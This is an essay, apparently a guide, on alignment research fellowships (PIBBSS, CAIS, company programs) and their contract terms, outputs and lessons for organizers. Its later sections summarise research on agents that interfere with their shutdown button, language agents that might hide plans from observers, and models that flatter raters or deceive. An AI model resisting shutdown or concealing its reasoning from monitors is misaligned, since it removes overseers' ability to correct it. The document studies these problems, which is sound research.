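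Some critics worry more about where researchers end up. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, offers doctoral fellowships to build a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". Its fellows must confirm that they know the institute's view of moving on to certain companies, even to join a safety team. A university that loses its only economist interested in alignment also loses the students she would have trained. But a postdoc whose contract is ending may have no academic job to stay in, and she might leave alignment if a company didn't hire her. The objection is therefore strongest when companies hire established professors, who would otherwise have stayed and taught.

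Company programs can close abruptly. OpenAI dissolved three safety-related teams in less than two years and lost the leaders of the team that ran the Fast Grants. Other funders also change course, as UK AISI has with the Alignment Project's second round, but a government institute that drops a funding round still employs the staff who advise its current grantees. For an academic, whether the company has to finish what it has already promised matters more than whether it will repeat the program.

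### Terms to ask for

A contract can reduce most of these risks at a modest cost. The terms below are proposals, and the figures are starting points for negotiation.

| Risk | Term | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Company chooses every question | One day a week for a question the fellow agrees with a scholar in the home field | A fifth of the fellow's time |
| Company blocks an unwelcome result | 30 days to comment and to remove confidential or dangerous details; after that the fellow may publish | Occasional bad publicity |
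| Company hides its influence | Each paper states who proposed the question, who paid and who read drafts | Almost nothing |
| Fellow can't continue without the company's models | Fellow keeps the data and code, with access to the same model versions for a year | Credits, and keeping old models running |
| University loses a teacher | Six months' notice, semester dates and money for replacement teaching | Slower hiring |
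| Company closes the program | Full payment at the start into an account that a university or nonprofit controls; a second named adviser | No way to take the money back |

The publication term needs careful wording. A company has good reasons to remove a working method for making a weapon, but an unlimited right to remove "sensitive" material could cover almost anything. The contract could name an outside scientist to settle disputes within two weeks. The advertisement for the Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship doesn't mention papers, so the first step there is to get a right to publish.

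People who write tests for Claude also need to be able to keep some of their cases out of its training. Once Anthropic trains a model on a philosopher's hard cases, a good score on them no longer shows how the model handles new ones. The philosopher could write 200 cases, give 100 to the company for training, and keep the rest for an independent test that she can publish. She would then have a paper that her department could judge, and Anthropic would learn whether the training had worked on cases the model hadn't seen.

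Advance payment matters most to students. If a company paid the $150,000 student fellowship in quarterly installments and stopped after the first, the student would lose $112,500. Putting the whole sum in a university account removes that risk, but it gives the university some of the control that OpenAI wanted students to have. The contract can address this by letting the student approve all spending.

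A postdoc with a new offer is in a poor position to demand any of this. Constellation, which runs a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, takes applications for Anthropic's main fellowship and is the contact for applicants to OpenAI's. It could ask both companies to accept the same standard terms before either advertises its next cohort.

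## Selecting, preparing and supporting a mixed cohort: the PIBBSS fellowship

PIBBSS has no AI models to sell, so its fellows avoid the conflicts of interest that come with company money. The difficulty for its organizers is that they put philosophers, neuroscientists and evolutionary biologists into one cohort and have about three months to help each of them produce a piece of alignment research that others can use. They have published a review of each of the first three cohorts, from 2022 to 2024, and are frank enough about their mistakes to help anyone planning a similar program.

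### Choosing 20 fellows from 121 applicants

In 2022 PIBBSS received 121 applications, invited about 60 applicants to do a work task and about 40 to an interview, and filled 20 places. About one applicant in six became a fellow, roughly ten times the estimated rate for Anthropic's main fellowship. The organizers counted only people who accepted, so they may have made more than 20 offers.

A work task is a sensible way to select among applicants from many fields. Two or three organizers can't tell a good genomics paper from an average one, and they may not know which prizes matter in chemistry. But they could ask the genomicist and the chemist the same unfamiliar question, such as where the comparison between natural selection and training a neural network fails, and compare their answers.

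The table sets the 2022 cohort beside the organizers' impression of who had applied.

| Home field | Fellows | Organizers' view of the applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | About 5 | Strong |
| Physics and complex systems | About 4 | Strong |
| Neuroscience and cognitive science | About 4 | Strong |
| Biology | About 3 | Acceptable |
| Economics | About 2 | Weak in institutional economics and political economy |
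| Computational social science | About 1 | Acceptable |
| Chemistry | About 1 | No comment |
| Law, political theory and sociology | None listed | Weak |

Philosophers of mind and neuroscientists already argue about whether machines can think, so they readily see that a call about intelligent behavior is meant for them. A constitutional lawyer may know a lot about stopping a powerful agent from abusing its authority, but she is less likely to realize that alignment researchers would want to hear it. This is only a guess at the cause, because the organizers didn't report how many people they had contacted in each field. Plenty of lawyers may also have seen the call and not been interested.

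Most of the fellows were new to the subject. Six of the 20 had almost no exposure to AI risk, 10 knew about it but had not followed the technical discussions, and four had technical exposure. This suited the program's purpose, since people who already read alignment papers need an introduction less, but it meant that 16 fellows had to learn the subject before they could choose a sensible question.

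Inexperience in research was harder to fix than unfamiliarity with AI risk, because six weeks of reading can give someone a fair picture of AI risk but can't teach research skills such as how to abandon a project that isn't working. Fellows who had done little research before struggled more during the summer and would have benefited from more structure. The organizers decided they would be less likely in future to accept people without graduate-level research experience or its equivalent, though they still thought an exception was sometimes worth making.

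### What each kind of support was for

The reading group ran for six weeks before the fellowship began and covered the main ideas about AI risk, so it took no time from the 12 weeks of research. Starting early also gave fellows time to raise basic doubts. A biologist who thinks the worry depends on machines becoming malicious should be able to say so in May, while there is still time to discuss it.

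At the start of the summer, fellows, mentors and a few guests met for a retreat outside Oxford. Some sessions introduced particular risks, such as instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals may seek the same means of achieving them, like money, computing power or staying switched on. There were also lectures on information theory and reinforcement learning theory, and an overview of open research areas. These gave people from different fields a common vocabulary.

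Other sessions at Oxford covered how to reason about AI systems that don't exist yet, including how to tell a good analogy from a misleading one. This skill matters more in a mixed cohort than in an ordinary machine-learning program, because analogies are often what the fellows contribute. A biologist, for example, might compare a model that flatters its human raters to a peacock with a showy tail, since in both cases selection favors traits that impress the judge. But peahens' preferences evolve over many generations, while a developer can change the rating rules overnight, so a prediction about how long the peacock's tail will stay showy may not apply to the model's flattery.

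During the research, the organizers held weekly check-ins and optional co-working sessions, and gave some fellows much more individual help than others. Fellows could work from a shared office in Prague or elsewhere, and the program paid for some travel to visit mentors. With fellows scattered like this, a weekly check-in may be the only way an organizer learns that someone is stuck.

An outside speaker gave a talk about every two weeks. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, spoke about shard theory, which describes a trained system's values as a collection of partial drives that different situations activate. The biologist Michael Levin spoke about agency at several levels in living things, and Simon DeDeo spoke about the theory of explanations. The organizers wanted to test whether alignment researchers and scientists in other fields could have a useful conversation. Seeing an established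 scientist from outside AI take the subject seriously probably also reassured some fellows.

The second retreat took place near Prague a few weeks before the fellowship ended, next to a summer school on alignment. Fellows presented their work while they still had time to act on criticism. They also practiced "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a single claim that would change both their minds. One topic was whether representations play a different kind of role in human thinking than in cell behavior. A neuroscientist and a cell biologist might find, for example, that their dispute depends on whether a cell can respond to something that is no longer there, a question they could then look up.

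The organizers were pleased with how well newcomers had learned about AI risk, but thought the program had taught too little machine learning. This hurt fellows working on today's AI systems more than those in agent foundations. The organizers planned to add lessons on machine-learning algorithms and interpretability.

### Progress that others couldn't read

PIBBSS judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows in 2022 had made interesting progress on promising research. Its examples included work on how the brain shapes its own rewards and on how well people could resist manipulation by future AI systems. PIBBSS's review did not link to any of this work, and a reader asked why.

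The organizers replied that much of it wasn't public yet. Some fellows had submitted manuscripts to academic venues, and others wanted to develop their projects further before publishing. A few projects needed a check for information that might be dangerous to release, and some had mainly informed the mentor's research. One of the two teams that studied goal-directed behavior as a dynamical system had posted two updates on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

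Each reason is fair enough for a particular project. But when most of a cohort has one, an alignment researcher who missed the retreats can learn almost nothing from the summer, and nobody outside can check the organizers' estimate of 6 to 10. Fellows also lose the chance to get early criticism. If a comment on a week-six draft shows that the central analogy is wrong, the author still has six weeks to do something else.

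PIBBSS thought this was perhaps the most important thing to improve. It partly blamed academic incentives, which led fellows to aim for papers when a forum post would have been quicker. It planned more structure for sharing results, including unfinished ones.

### The 2023 changes

The second program ran from June to September 2023, with 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Nora and Dusan estimated that organizing it took about one and a half full-time jobs, which works out to one full-time organizer for every 12 fellows. Two people split the work, with outside help on assessing applications, leading reading groups and building software.

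Fellows worked remotely for the first half, as many had the year before. For the remaining six weeks, everyone lived and worked in Prague, with office space and accommodation provided. The organizers believed this greatly helped the research and the fellows' motivation. One fellow wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages in about six weeks at the Prague office.

Each fellow also wrote three reports, at the start, middle and end. Each report covered the goal, the plan and the progress so far. It also included a theory of change and a pre-mortem, which academics seldom have to write. A theory of change sets out the steps by which a result would make AI safer. In a pre-mortem, the author imagines the project has failed and explains why.

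For an ecologist who wants to study how text changes as language models rewrite one another's work, the first report might look like this:

- Goal: find out whether some traits of a text survive 50 rounds of rewriting while others disappear.
- Theory of change: if boastful claims survive and caveats disappear, developers should check chains of AI agents for the same drift.
- Pre-mortem: "We spent five weeks arguing about what counts as a trait and ran the experiment once."

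From the last line, she knows that on Monday she should choose three traits she can count, and an organizer has something definite to ask about at the midpoint.

The program ended with a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors. Having to present to an audience on a fixed date forces people to decide what they have found, even if a paper is still months away.

Nora and Dusan were considerably happier with the output than in 2022, and recorded only one of the 18 fellows as submitting no written work. They partly credited the reports and their own closer attention. But the average fellow also had about three more years of research experience than in the first cohort, and most were now finishing a doctorate or already postdocs, a stage by which people have usually completed several papers. The program also changed its location and deadlines that year, so nobody can say how much the reports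 contributed. They are still worth copying, because each takes only a few hours to write and they would help an organizer notice trouble even if they had no effect on output.

### Five projects and what became of them

Nora and Dusan described all the 2023 projects in their review but marked only one as published, a paper by Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, on using tort law, the law of compensation for harm, to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The difficulty is that the threat of being sued does little to make a company careful about a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, because the company can't pay for it and no insurer will cover it.

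Weil's answer combined strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it wasn't negligent, with punitive damages. Suppose that for every 1,000 accidents of a certain kind, one would be a catastrophe costing $100 billion. A court could add about $100 million to the damages in each of the smaller accidents. The company would then be paying for the catastrophe in advance, which would give it a reason to prevent the whole class of accidents. The proposal is about governing AI developers, so it only loosely fits a narrow definition of alignment. It was the one project marked as published, and it came from law, a field from which the program had struggled to get applicants.

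Matthew Lutz had studied army ants, which link their bodies into bridges and scaffolds. He wanted to know what abilities might emerge in a group of language models but not in a single, more powerful one, and whether such a group could go wrong in ways that testing one model wouldn't reveal. He ran a range of experiments on these questions.

Such experiments should compare a group of models with the same number of copies working separately. If one copy of a model solves a task 20% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten separate copies will solve it. A group of ten that succeeds 85% of the time may look like a superorganism, but it has done worse than the separate copies if someone can recognize the right answer. A biologist used to asking what an ant colony can do that individual ants can't is well prepared to notice this.

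Lutz's fellowship does not seem to have produced a public paper. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025), which tests how well language models coordinate in a swarm, cites two of his papers on army ants. Researchers in this area evidently find his biology relevant, but those papers report his earlier work, so we can learn little from them about what the summer added.

Nischal Mainali brought a method from neuroscience. Researchers who record many neurons at once can treat each moment of activity as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, then study the shape the points make. If a brain's responses to cats form one tight cloud and its responses to dogs form another far away, a simple rule can separate them, but it can't if the clouds overlap. Language models are in some ways better subjects than brains, because researchers can record every unit exactly and repeat the experiment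 as often as they like.

In the final survey, a fellow who had learned about this approach wrote that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might be useless for interpretability. The fellow still thought population geometry deserved a place beside mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's computations step by step. Learning which of a field's tools don't transfer is a result, though it rarely becomes a paper. The approach did reappear in the next cohort, when Jan Bauer studied the geometry of how models learn from the examples in a prompt.

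Martín Soto worked on updateless decision theory, a topic in agent foundations. Under this theory, you should follow the policy that would have looked best before you learned your situation. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, you get $10,000, but only if the predictor expects you would have paid $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for your $100. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), so an updateless agent pays.

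Soto studied the case in which the uncertain fact is logical, for example when the payout depends on whether the millionth digit of pi is even instead of on a coin toss. An agent could calculate the digit, but to stay updateless it would then have to choose as if it hadn't. It isn't obvious which calculations an agent should ignore in this way, since an agent that ignored all of them couldn't reason at all. Soto looked for an algorithm that met a list of loosely stated requirements, and found one that met many of them but not some important ones. He also charted which requirements conflict. Nora and Dusan called the results significant. In the mentors' survey, one mentor described learning from a fellow a theorem about when an agent's decision procedure is stable under its own reflection. In a small theoretical field, researchers may use a result privately like this well before anyone cites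 it.

#### Does training find the solutions that theory predicts?

The fifth project, by Guillaume Corlouer, tested a claim in singular learning theory, one of the topics in Iliad's course. The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible settings of a model at once. But developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from one setting and changes it in small steps to reduce the model's error. The steps are partly random because each uses only a few training examples.

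A model with a single adjustable number *w* can show how a Bayesian learner and SGD could differ. Suppose its error is *w*²(*w* − 1)⁴, so that *w* = 0 and *w* = 1 both fit perfectly, but the valley around 1 is much flatter. Settings with an error below 0.0001 fill a stretch about 0.02 wide around 0 and about 0.2 wide around 1. For an error below 0.00000001, the widths are about 0.0002 and 0.02. The flat valley is therefore ten times as wide at the first threshold and a hundred times as wide at the second. As data accumulates, smaller errors matter more, and the Bayesian learner puts more of its probability on the flat valley, while SGD may stay in the valley it reaches first.

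Corlouer simulated many runs of SGD on similarly simple models, with one or two parameters. When SGD left an ordinary region for a singular one, like the flat valley, it behaved as the theory predicts. But it also seemed to get stuck in some singular regions, which slowed it down and made it much less likely to reach another region. So results about Bayesian learners may not apply to real training.

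The question was well chosen, because mathematicians are still working on it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies a mathematical version for small learning rates, and acknowledges that there is little reason in advance to expect practical training methods to prefer singular solutions. Many neural networks, including those whose units switch on abruptly at a threshold, would need a separate theory. This continuing interest shows that a newcomer's summer project could reach a question specialists care about, though it doesn't show that anyone has built on Corlouer's simulations.

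### Three months in London

In 2024 the program moved to LISA, a shared workspace for AI safety in London, and everyone stayed for the full three months. PIBBSS hired a program director, Clem von Stengel, who also organized events with researchers in the city. Fellows liked the office and the catering. One wrote that working there was definitely better than working from home or from an office without alignment researchers.

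The organizers cut the closing retreat to save money and regretted it. They had underestimated the value of a clear ending, and said they would bring the retreat back if they could afford it. Feedback also included requests for a more cohesive cohort, more help after the program and more technical support for experiments. The wish for cohesion is surprising because the fellows had just spent three months in one building, twice as long as the 2023 cohort had spent together. Sharing an office with dozens of other AI safety researchers may have made it easier for fellows to drift away from their own cohort.

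Of the 12 fellows, one was part-time and one was a journalist who spent the summer learning the subject for future articles. Everyone except the journalist has a recorded talk. By the time of the review, at least five had also written something: a full paper, two forum posts, a published work in progress and an extended abstract accepted by AAMAS, a conference on systems of interacting agents. PIBBSS considered the output closer to publication than in 2023, and one mentor called a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", which is believable praise for a newcomer.

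Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that each ideally stand for one concept. If two unrelated features are each active on 1% of words, they should appear together on about one word in 10,000. Clarke found that co-occurrence was heavy-tailed, with some features appearing together far more often than they would if they were unrelated. A researcher who interprets such features one at a time could miss what they represent as a group. The finding appeared as a forum post, and at the time of the review Clarke was preparing it for publication.

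The conference abstract came from Aron Vallinder's project on indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have a reputation for helping others. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*, he had populations of language-model agents play economic games and studied when stable norms of cooperation evolve. Another fellow, Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on the smaller terms that the usual formula in singular learning theory leaves out. His project continued a line of research that Corlouer had approached by simulation a year earlier. Wesley Erickson, in the same cohort as Liokumovich, studied the noise in SGD. A program can gain a good deal by passing one cohort's open questions to the next, because fellows then don't have to spend part of the summer looking for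 a problem.

### A new name and a winter in Cape Town

PIBBSS added a cooperative AI track for 2025, supported by the Cooperative AI Foundation. By then PIBBSS had funded around 50 people. It counted more than 73 alumni in mid-2026, so the 2025 cohort probably had at least 20 fellows, unless that count included the 2026 cohort, which was then in London. PIBBSS doesn't seem to have published a review of either cohort, so the public record of what worked ends in 2024.

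The fellowship kept the name PIBBSS when the organization became PrincInt. For summer 2026, PrincInt offered $4,000 a month in London, with housing support. The Cape Town winter cohort gets $3,000 a month, but the program covers accommodation, meals on working days and a return flight. The bedroom is private, though the apartment may be shared, according to Ogar (2026), in *PIBBSS Fellowship 2026-2027 ($3,000 stipend)*. A postdoc who lives alone might well save more in Cape Town than in London, but someone with a partner and a child would have to find and pay for a larger place.

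The first winter program was due to run from November 2026 to February 2027 with about 20 fellows, the size of the original cohort. These months include the long university vacation in the southern hemisphere but fall during the teaching year in Europe and North America, so northern applicants are likely to be people without classes to teach. PIBBSS planned to give its final decisions by mid-September, which left successful applicants six to eleven weeks to arrange leave and travel, depending on when in November the program started.

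The organization had some experience in the city. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes an earlier fellowship that built on PIBBSS's methods. AI Safety South Africa mainly ran it, with the University of Cape Town and PrincInt as partners. If a group on another continent can use the design, the design may not depend too heavily on the people who invented it.

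The winter cohort has much the same structure as earlier ones, with a remote reading group beforehand, an opening retreat, a reinstated closing retreat, and a symposium in spring 2027. Selection has changed more. In the first of four stages, applicants send a résumé and a statement of 600 to 800 words, with optional samples of past work. The other three stages are interviews, in which the applicant and the organizers develop a project proposal and look for a suitable mentor, so applicants don't need to arrive with an idea. This takes more conversation with each serious candidate than the 2022 process did, but fellows should start the first day with a question and someone to discuss it with.

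PIBBSS now invites people from a wider range of fields. The 2022 program sought people mainly from the brain sciences, biology, physics, philosophy of science, and economic, legal and political theory. The winter call adds mathematics, linguistics, media studies and the humanities. It no longer names law, although lawyers can apply because the list isn't exhaustive. Leaving law out seems a mistake after Weil's paper. It would be easy to add, and a law professor skimming the list will probably stop reading if her field isn't there.

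Media scholars and historians may also need a different introduction from the one that worked for physicists. A lecture on information theory starts physicists on familiar ground, but it could make a historian think the program isn't meant for her. The organizers could offer her a session on how institutions have kept control of experts whose work they couldn't check, and let her teach part of it.

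### A checklist for organizers

- Choose people who know how to do research, and teach them about AI yourself. In 2022 the newcomers to AI risk learned it faster than the organizers had expected, but fellows with little research experience struggled.
- Recruit separately in law, political theory and sociology, and name these fields in the call. General outreach brought few good applications from them in 2022, yet the only 2023 project marked as published was a lawyer's.
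- Finish the introductory reading before the paid research starts, and include some practical machine learning. The 2022 reading group explained AI risk well, but fellows working on today's models still lacked technical background.
- Ask for a short written report at the start, middle and end. Too little of the first cohort's work reached readers, whereas 17 of the 18 fellows in 2023 submitted something in writing.
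- Announce the date of a public symposium on the first day. About 170 people came in 2023, and in 2024 the talks were the one output that nearly every fellow produced.
- Bring the whole cohort together for at least six weeks, and give its members regular time with each other. The Prague residency worked well, but three months in a busy London office still left people wanting a closer group.
- Protect the closing retreat when the budget shrinks. PIBBSS cut it in 2024 and missed it more than expected.
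- Pay an engineer to help fellows with experiments for a few hours a week. As more of the 2024 projects used current AI models, more technical support was one of the main requests.
- Update the list of projects after one year and again after three, with links to papers and to anyone who has used them. The 2023 review appeared only months after the program, so its single "published" label tells a funder very little about the other 17 fellows.

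## Running a fellowship for one discipline: philosophers

An organizer who recruits from a single discipline can skip some of what PIBBSS had to arrange, because the fellows already share a vocabulary and a sense of what counts as a good argument. They can criticize one another's drafts from the first week. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran a fellowship of this kind for philosophers in San Francisco in 2023, the year of the second PIBBSS cohort.

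### Seven months in San Francisco

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) works on AI safety, which includes alignment and other ways of preventing harm from AI. In *About Us*, CAIS argued for bringing in philosophers on the grounds that the field's concepts were still "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined". Fellows were to find an unclear idea in the existing literature, analyze it, and publish something that would help researchers and policymakers decide which risks to work on.

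Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks (2022), in *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, offered $60,000, a housing stipend and students' university fees for work from January to August 2023. The $60,000 comes to about $8,600 a month, nearly three times what PIBBSS pays its winter cohort in Cape Town. In the comments, the organizers said that fellows would work full-time and would have to do any unrelated research in their free time. One interested reader was unsure about taking seven months out of a doctorate.

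The announcement was aimed at doctoral students and postdocs, but some of the dozen people who came were more senior. Simon Goldstein was an associate professor in Australia. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, Nathaniel Sharadin and Nick Laskowski were assistant professors. Elliott Thornley was a postdoc at Oxford, and Jacqueline Harding and Harry Lloyd were doctoral students at Stanford and Yale.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists 13 guest speakers. Nine came from philosophy or ethics, including Peter Railton, Hilary Greaves and L.A. Paul, and four from machine learning. CAIS doesn't seem to have published a weekly timetable or a list of mentors, so it is hard to tell how much time the fellows spent with people who build AI systems. Halfway through the fellowship, they posted drafts on the Alignment Forum as *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*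 and asked for comments, as PIBBSS had wished more of its 2022 fellows would do.

Open Philanthropy recommended a $1,433,000 grant to cover the fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well models withstand inputs designed to fool them), and competition prizes. Twelve grants of $60,000 to fellows would total $720,000, about half of the money. Nobody has published how the rest was divided, so we can't calculate the full cost per fellow.

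### Counting the papers

The Center for AI Safety's count of the fellows' papers has grown from 18 on the program page to 21 in *AISN #28* (2023) and more than 25 on a 2026 page. The increase is plausible because philosophy papers take a long time to finish, but none of the three counts comes with a full list.

The program page names 13 papers from February to October 2023. Journals had accepted four, and the other nine were drafts. Some of this work probably began before the fellowship. At a conference in March 2023, two months after arriving, Harding presented research on how language models represent information, and a paper on the subject was one of the four accepted.

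Four of the nine drafts later appeared in a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal. Kirk-Giannini edited the issue with Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS. They set a submission deadline of 1 November 2023 and received more than 30 papers. The issue came out in 2025 with 22 papers, according to the contents list in the Dutch national library's Digitale Bibliotheek. A fellow is the first-listed author on nine of them. If all 22 came from the original submissions, the editors may have accepted as many as 70% of submissions, a far higher share than such a journal usually accepts. One editor had also been a fellow and co-wrote a paper in the issue. Publication in this issue is therefore weaker evidence of quality than publication in the journal usually is.

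But the other 13 papers may be the fellowship's best result. They brought in philosophers CAIS had not paid, including some who disagreed with it. David Thorstad contributed "Against the singularity hypothesis", and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind wrote about alignment as the fair treatment of competing claims. A funder who wants links between two communities should value this more than a few extra papers by the fellows.

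### Would agents that plan in English be safer?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that building AI agents as language agents makes them easier to control. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model. If someone asks it to organize a party, the program stores that goal as an English sentence, prompts the model for a plan, saves the plan and each new observation as text, then prompts the model for the next step. Anyone can open the files and read the agent's goal and plan.

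The argument is that the chance of losing control of an advanced AI system depends on how hard it is to align, and that this design eases three of the difficulties:

- Developers don't have to turn the goal into a numerical reward, which is easy to get subtly wrong.
- They don't have to hope that the agent learned the intended goal in training instead of another that happened to earn the same rewards.
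- They can read the agent's reasons, which they can't do with the activity inside a neural network.

All of this assumes that the text in the files determines what the agent does. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted the paper on the Alignment Forum, one reader asked about the security of the underlying model, which earlier researchers had thought costly to ensure. In a similar discussion elsewhere, a critic expected developers to train the model to behave as an agent, which could give it goals that never appear in the files. The reply was that this would be a different kind of system. The model in a true language agent forgets everything between calls, so to misuse the agent it would have to notice that it was running inside one, form its own plan, and hide that plan in the agent's memory where no observer would spot it.

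That was a good answer for the chatbots of early 2023. It is less convincing now that AI companies routinely use reinforcement learning to train models for long tasks, much as the critic expected. The files are still useful to anyone monitoring an agent, but they may no longer give a complete account.

In another reply, this one from within philosophy, Yum objected that if language agents are easy to align with anyone's goals, they are also easy to align with a terrorist's. Kirk-Giannini shared many of Yum's concerns but pointed out that the original claim was only about losing control of AI, not about misuse. The defense is fair, though it makes the claim narrower than the title suggests. The remaining disagreement is about how much language agents change each risk. If they cut the risk of losing control from 10% to 5% and raised the risk of catastrophic misuse from 5% to 8%, people would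 still be safer overall, but neither side has a good way to estimate those numbers.

### An agent that leaves its off switch alone

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often interfere with the button, even to their own detriment.

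Rewarding an agent for being shut down is a fragile way to stop it from interfering with its shutdown button. Suppose an agent expects to earn 100 points if it keeps running, so its designers promise it 100 points for being shut down. It then has no reason to touch the button. If it later finds a way to earn 101 points by running, it will sacrifice up to one point to block the button. If its prospects fall to 99, it gains by getting someone to press the button. To prevent both, the designers would have to keep the two rewards equal at all times.

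Patience makes the problem worse. Take an agent that earns 10 points a day and values each day's points at half those of the day before. Everything it will earn from tomorrow onward is worth 10 points to it today. If it discounts by only 1% a day, the same future is worth 990 points, so it would give up 99 times as many points to stay on. Developers want agents that can plan for months, and those agents have the most to lose from being switched off.

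Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Suppose an agent will earn 10 points in a short run and 100 in a long one, with a 50% chance that someone presses the shutdown button early. The agent can give up one point to cut that chance to 10%. An ordinary agent would do so, because its expected score rises from 55 to 90. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. Giving up the point would leave it with 9 instead of 10 in a short run and 99 instead of 100 in a long one, so it doesn't interfere with the button.

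Alignment researchers took this seriously and raised objections. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* sets a more demanding goal, in which pressing the button also makes the AI shut down its tools and any agents it has created. An agent with no preference about how long it runs doesn't obviously have a reason to stop its copies. Another critic doubted that training could produce such preferences. The agent has to learn to spend resources freely on its goals except when doing so would amount to resisting shutdown, and it might not apply that exception in situations unlike those it trained on. An experiment might settle this doubt, but further theorems can't.

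Another fellow, D'Alessandro (2024), argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that having good moral rules is only weakly connected to being safe. Many people assume that such rules would make an AI system safe, and rules against causing harm look especially promising. But a strict rule against exposing anyone to harm without their consent seems to count against having children, since nobody consents to being born and every life contains some harm. A powerful system that took the rule literally might try to end human reproduction. A developer could answer that no company would train a model on one absolute rule, but the example still shows that developers need to test a model's safety separately from the quality of its moral reasoning.

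### How far the work traveled

Philosophers clearly read these papers. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, where Thornley worked, cites the language agents paper as an example of careful threat modeling. Most of the papers that PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, lists as citing related work are also in philosophy journals. The field now has enough people to sustain long debates. In *AI Survival Stories*, which opened the first volume of the new journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) answered a set of critics.

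There are fewer signs that the work reached engineers. Twelve of the 13 papers on the program page had only philosophers as authors. The exception was a survey of how AI systems deceive people, which Goldstein wrote with Peter Park, Hendrycks and others at CAIS. Thornley's "There are No Coherence Theorems", another early draft, argued against the claim about bad trades and consistent preferences. Despite three years of publicity, that objection was missing from Iliad's 2026 course for mathematicians entering alignment, and a commenter objected to the claim there.

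Some of the philosophers' work wasn't meant for engineers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that people should judge each effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without drawing arbitrary lines between kinds of harm. That argument could help a funder decide whether research on biased hiring software belongs in a safety program, but it probably wouldn't help someone train a model.

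The fellows tried to reach technical researchers. They received $50,000 for a workshop to bring philosophers and technical researchers together, and Sharadin set up a two-day workshop on AI benchmarks at the University of Hong Kong for March 2024. As with most workshops, the public record doesn't show what anyone did differently afterwards.

### No second cohort

In 2022 the organizers said they would be "excited to run this again next year" if the first round went well. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) calls the fellowship a success, but its *CAIS Field Building* lists the fellowship under past projects, and CAIS doesn't seem to have explained why it never ran a second round.

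Its successor is the 2026 AI and Society Fellowship, for economists, lawyers, scholars of international relations and people in related fields. CAIS chose these fields because it expected AI to raise questions about wealth and power. The new program is much shorter and runs from June to August, when most American professors don't teach. Fellows can finish with initial results instead of a complete paper. One of the fellows was Christian Turner, a law professor at the University of Georgia.

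Philosophers had other options by then, most of them shorter. According to *Our Fellowship*, the Future Impact Group (FIG) matches people with experienced researchers for 12 weeks of part-time remote work. At 5 to 10 hours a week, this totals 60 to 120 hours, compared with roughly 1,200 in the CAIS program. In spring 2025 Thornley offered to supervise FIG projects on questions such as whether training agents to be impatient would keep them under control, and expected a blog post first and perhaps a joint paper later. These projects would have suited a philosopher who couldn't leave a doctorate for seven months. Other FIG projects needed programmers, and CAIS itself wanted people who had taken several deep learning courses and already co-written a research paper.

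Universities also offered places. *VISITING FELLOWSHIP* (Henke, 2025) advertised six weeks at the Institute of Philosophy in London, and the AI & Humanity Lab in Hong Kong hired Frank Hong, one of the CAIS fellows, as a postdoc. For philosophers willing to work at a company, Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship pays much more, though mostly for work on Claude's abilities. There may now be no close equivalent to the 2023 program, which offered seven months of full-time alignment research among other philosophers.

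### One discipline or several?

The 2023 programs at CAIS and PIBBSS make a useful comparison, although the CAIS fellows had more than twice as long.

| | CAIS philosophers | PIBBSS mixed cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | About 12 | 18 |
| Length | Seven months | Three months |
| Known source of outside advice | 13 guest speakers | 11 mentors |
| Early publications | Four journal papers by October 2023 | One project marked as published within months |
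| Main route to specialists | Philosophy journals and the Alignment Forum | Mentors and a public symposium |

The philosophers had an obvious place to publish, and their colleagues could review a proof about preferences without learning a new method. A PIBBSS biologist, by contrast, might have been the only person in the cohort able to judge a claim about ants. The single-discipline program looks like the safer choice for a postdoc who needs papers that a philosophy department will credit.

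Mixing disciplines doesn't necessarily give fellows contact with engineers, since a group of a biologist, a lawyer and a philosopher may include no one who can train a model. PIBBSS fellows had mentors, and Nora and Dusan report that most mentors worked with only one fellow. An organizer could provide similar mentoring to a cohort of philosophers and keep the advantages of a shared discipline.

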